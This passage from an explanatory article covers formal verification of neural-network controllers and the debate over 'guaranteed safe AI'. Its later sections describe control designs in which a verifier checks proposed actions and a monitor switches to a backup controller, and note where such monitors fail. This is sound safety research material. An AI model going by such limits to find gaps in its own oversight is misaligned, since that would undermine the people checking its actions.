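At v = 10, for example, the car may coast only if the gap is more than 20 metres.

In the second proof, which concerns the network, the solver searches for values of d and v that satisfy the invariant but make the network coast when coasting is not permitted. If there are none, every decision keeps the car within the invariant, so the next decision also starts there. Teuber and colleagues prove in general that this makes the car safe for an unlimited time, so the solver only has to check a single decision.

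The term v² makes the condition nonlinear, but most specialised verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curves in linear pieces and pass these to a verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, they examine the surrounding region in which the network is linear. An SMT solver can then check the exact condition there with only the network's inputs as variables.

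Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU units and is used after a particular previous advisory. For aircraft in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, a network advised a climbing pilot to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. For the unsafe networks, the method found all the regions of failure, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. Engineers can use these regions for retraining or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

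A proof for the cruise control would still depend on the braking assumed in the model. Suppose the car is 20.5 metres behind the one in front and closing at 10 metres per second, so the controller may coast. One second later, the gap is 10.5 metres, which is enough if the brakes work as assumed. On a wet road that reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres and hits the one in front. The crash happens even though the network's outputs satisfy every rule, because the differential equations overstate the braking on that road.

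### Disturbances outside the region

A stability region has to include the disturbances that occur in use, and a box with one range per knob can be too small even if each range seems wide. Suppose each knob's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the radius is 0.5. For one knob, the error exceeds the radius in about 4.6% of devices. With ten knobs and independent errors, at least one knob's error exceeds the radius in 37% of devices. A radius of 0.75 reduces this to 2.7%, but fewer configurations will be stable over the larger region.

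Correlation between errors changes both the risk of leaving the box and the part of the box that matters most. If temperature shifts all ten knobs by the same amount, their errors leave the box together, in only 4.6% of devices. But errors near a corner become common, so a designer can't dismiss the corners as unlikely. All ten errors lie between 0.25 and 0.5 in the same direction in 27% of these devices, compared with about one in 230 million if the errors are independent.

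If the worst point in the region is rare, the designer may care more about the average output. The SMLP manual notes that the optimisation problem could also maximise the mean across the region. This would be a poor choice for a safety requirement, because the mean can be high even when a few points are dangerous.

Other disturbances, such as heat and ageing, can change the output without moving the knobs. If all the training data come from new circuits at room temperature, these disturbances may make the real output differ from the model's prediction at every setting. A larger radius does not reliably allow for this. The designer can include temperature as an input and measure the circuit over the full temperature range, or include the possible change in e.

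The aircraft networks show how much an assumption about the surroundings can matter. Two of them were safe in level flight, but Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both when they searched some cases where the other aircraft was climbing or descending. They also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its operating range.

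### Conditions that nobody can write as a formula

"The output is at least 5" is a formula about a number that the network computes. Nobody can state "the network recognises every pedestrian" formally, because that would require a formula over pixel values that defines which images show a pedestrian. A verifier can check that small changes to a particular photograph do not alter the answer, but this check does not cover a pedestrian in another pose or in fog.

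Sometimes engineers can write the condition for the whole system instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) points out that they can define safety for an autonomous vehicle even if they cannot define correct object detection. For example, a formula can require a moving car to stay at least one metre from every person. A proof would still need an assumption such as "the car detects every person within 30 metres in time to brake". Engineers would have to support that assumption with tests, so the detection problem would remain, but they would know how reliable the detector has to be.

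A condition can also be precise but incomplete. If an amplifier's designer requires only a strong signal, the solver may return a setting that makes the amplifier overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues relate such problems to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An amplifier with a strong signal may usually work, but a search for the strongest possible signal will also find settings where it doesn't.

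### The dispute over general AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend this kind of guarantee to advanced AI. In their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", a world model describes the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI or its outputs against both. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm.

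The world model may be wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε in each step, a policy proven safe for n steps remains safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A model can also allow for several possibilities without assigning probabilities to them. For example, it can list everything a person might do, and the verifier must then show that the policy is safe in every case.

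Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not prove that it would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Other threats are much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas researchers in 2022 could simulate a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Even with a suitable proof, a buyer would not know whether the machine in front of them was the one the proof described.

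Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves that an AI is safe relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches reality. He also considers networks with billions of weights far too large for formal verification.

Ammann answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that can really happen. For example, the statement "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true without predicting the temperature. For viruses, one could check whether any viral protein can help the virus enter a human cell, without simulating a body. On its own, this test would also flag useful gene therapies and drugs. Ammann therefore suggests developing antibodies against the flagged proteins and refusing to synthesise those for which no antibody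 can be found.

The size of the network matters less if the verifier checks each proposed action instead of the weights. Ammann describes a design in which a powerful controller may act only if a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Likewise, the car with cruise control may coast only if it can still brake in time. A monitor also compares observations with the world model and switches to the backup if they disagree. This helps if the disagreement appears early enough, but on the wet road it might appear only when the car brakes.

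Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify which statements are safe in open conversation. It is more promising for systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dickson's examples of misinformation and complex human behaviour are largely outside the uses Ammann defends, which narrows their disagreement considerably, though they still disagree about biology.

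*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the AI's whole class of world models is wrong. This is the surrogate problem without a known bound on e. Adding possibilities to the model helps only if the true one is among them.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They prove that no system can meet all three of these strict definitions. The result does not rule out a guarantee for a controller with a limited task, because such a controller does not have to match people at everything.

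The idea still has institutional support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction, but notes that suitable world models remain hard to build. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first led and Ammann now directs.

In November 2025, the programme broadened its focus from controllers for physical systems to mathematical tools for a wider range of uses, including software and hardware. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gave two main reasons for the change: general AI models were improving faster than expected, and results in information technology come sooner. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

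In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considered it less likely by May 2026 that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and will turn to physical systems as the tools mature. Software is better suited to verification because a program is already a formal object, although the hardware it runs on and the people who use it are not. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verification practical for much more of the infrastructure around AI, but acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk.

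Ammann expects AI agents to produce many more proofs than people can read. People would then have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help enough with modelling and specification. The programme is now funding tools for that work, including some that show people surprising consequences of a specification before they rely on it.
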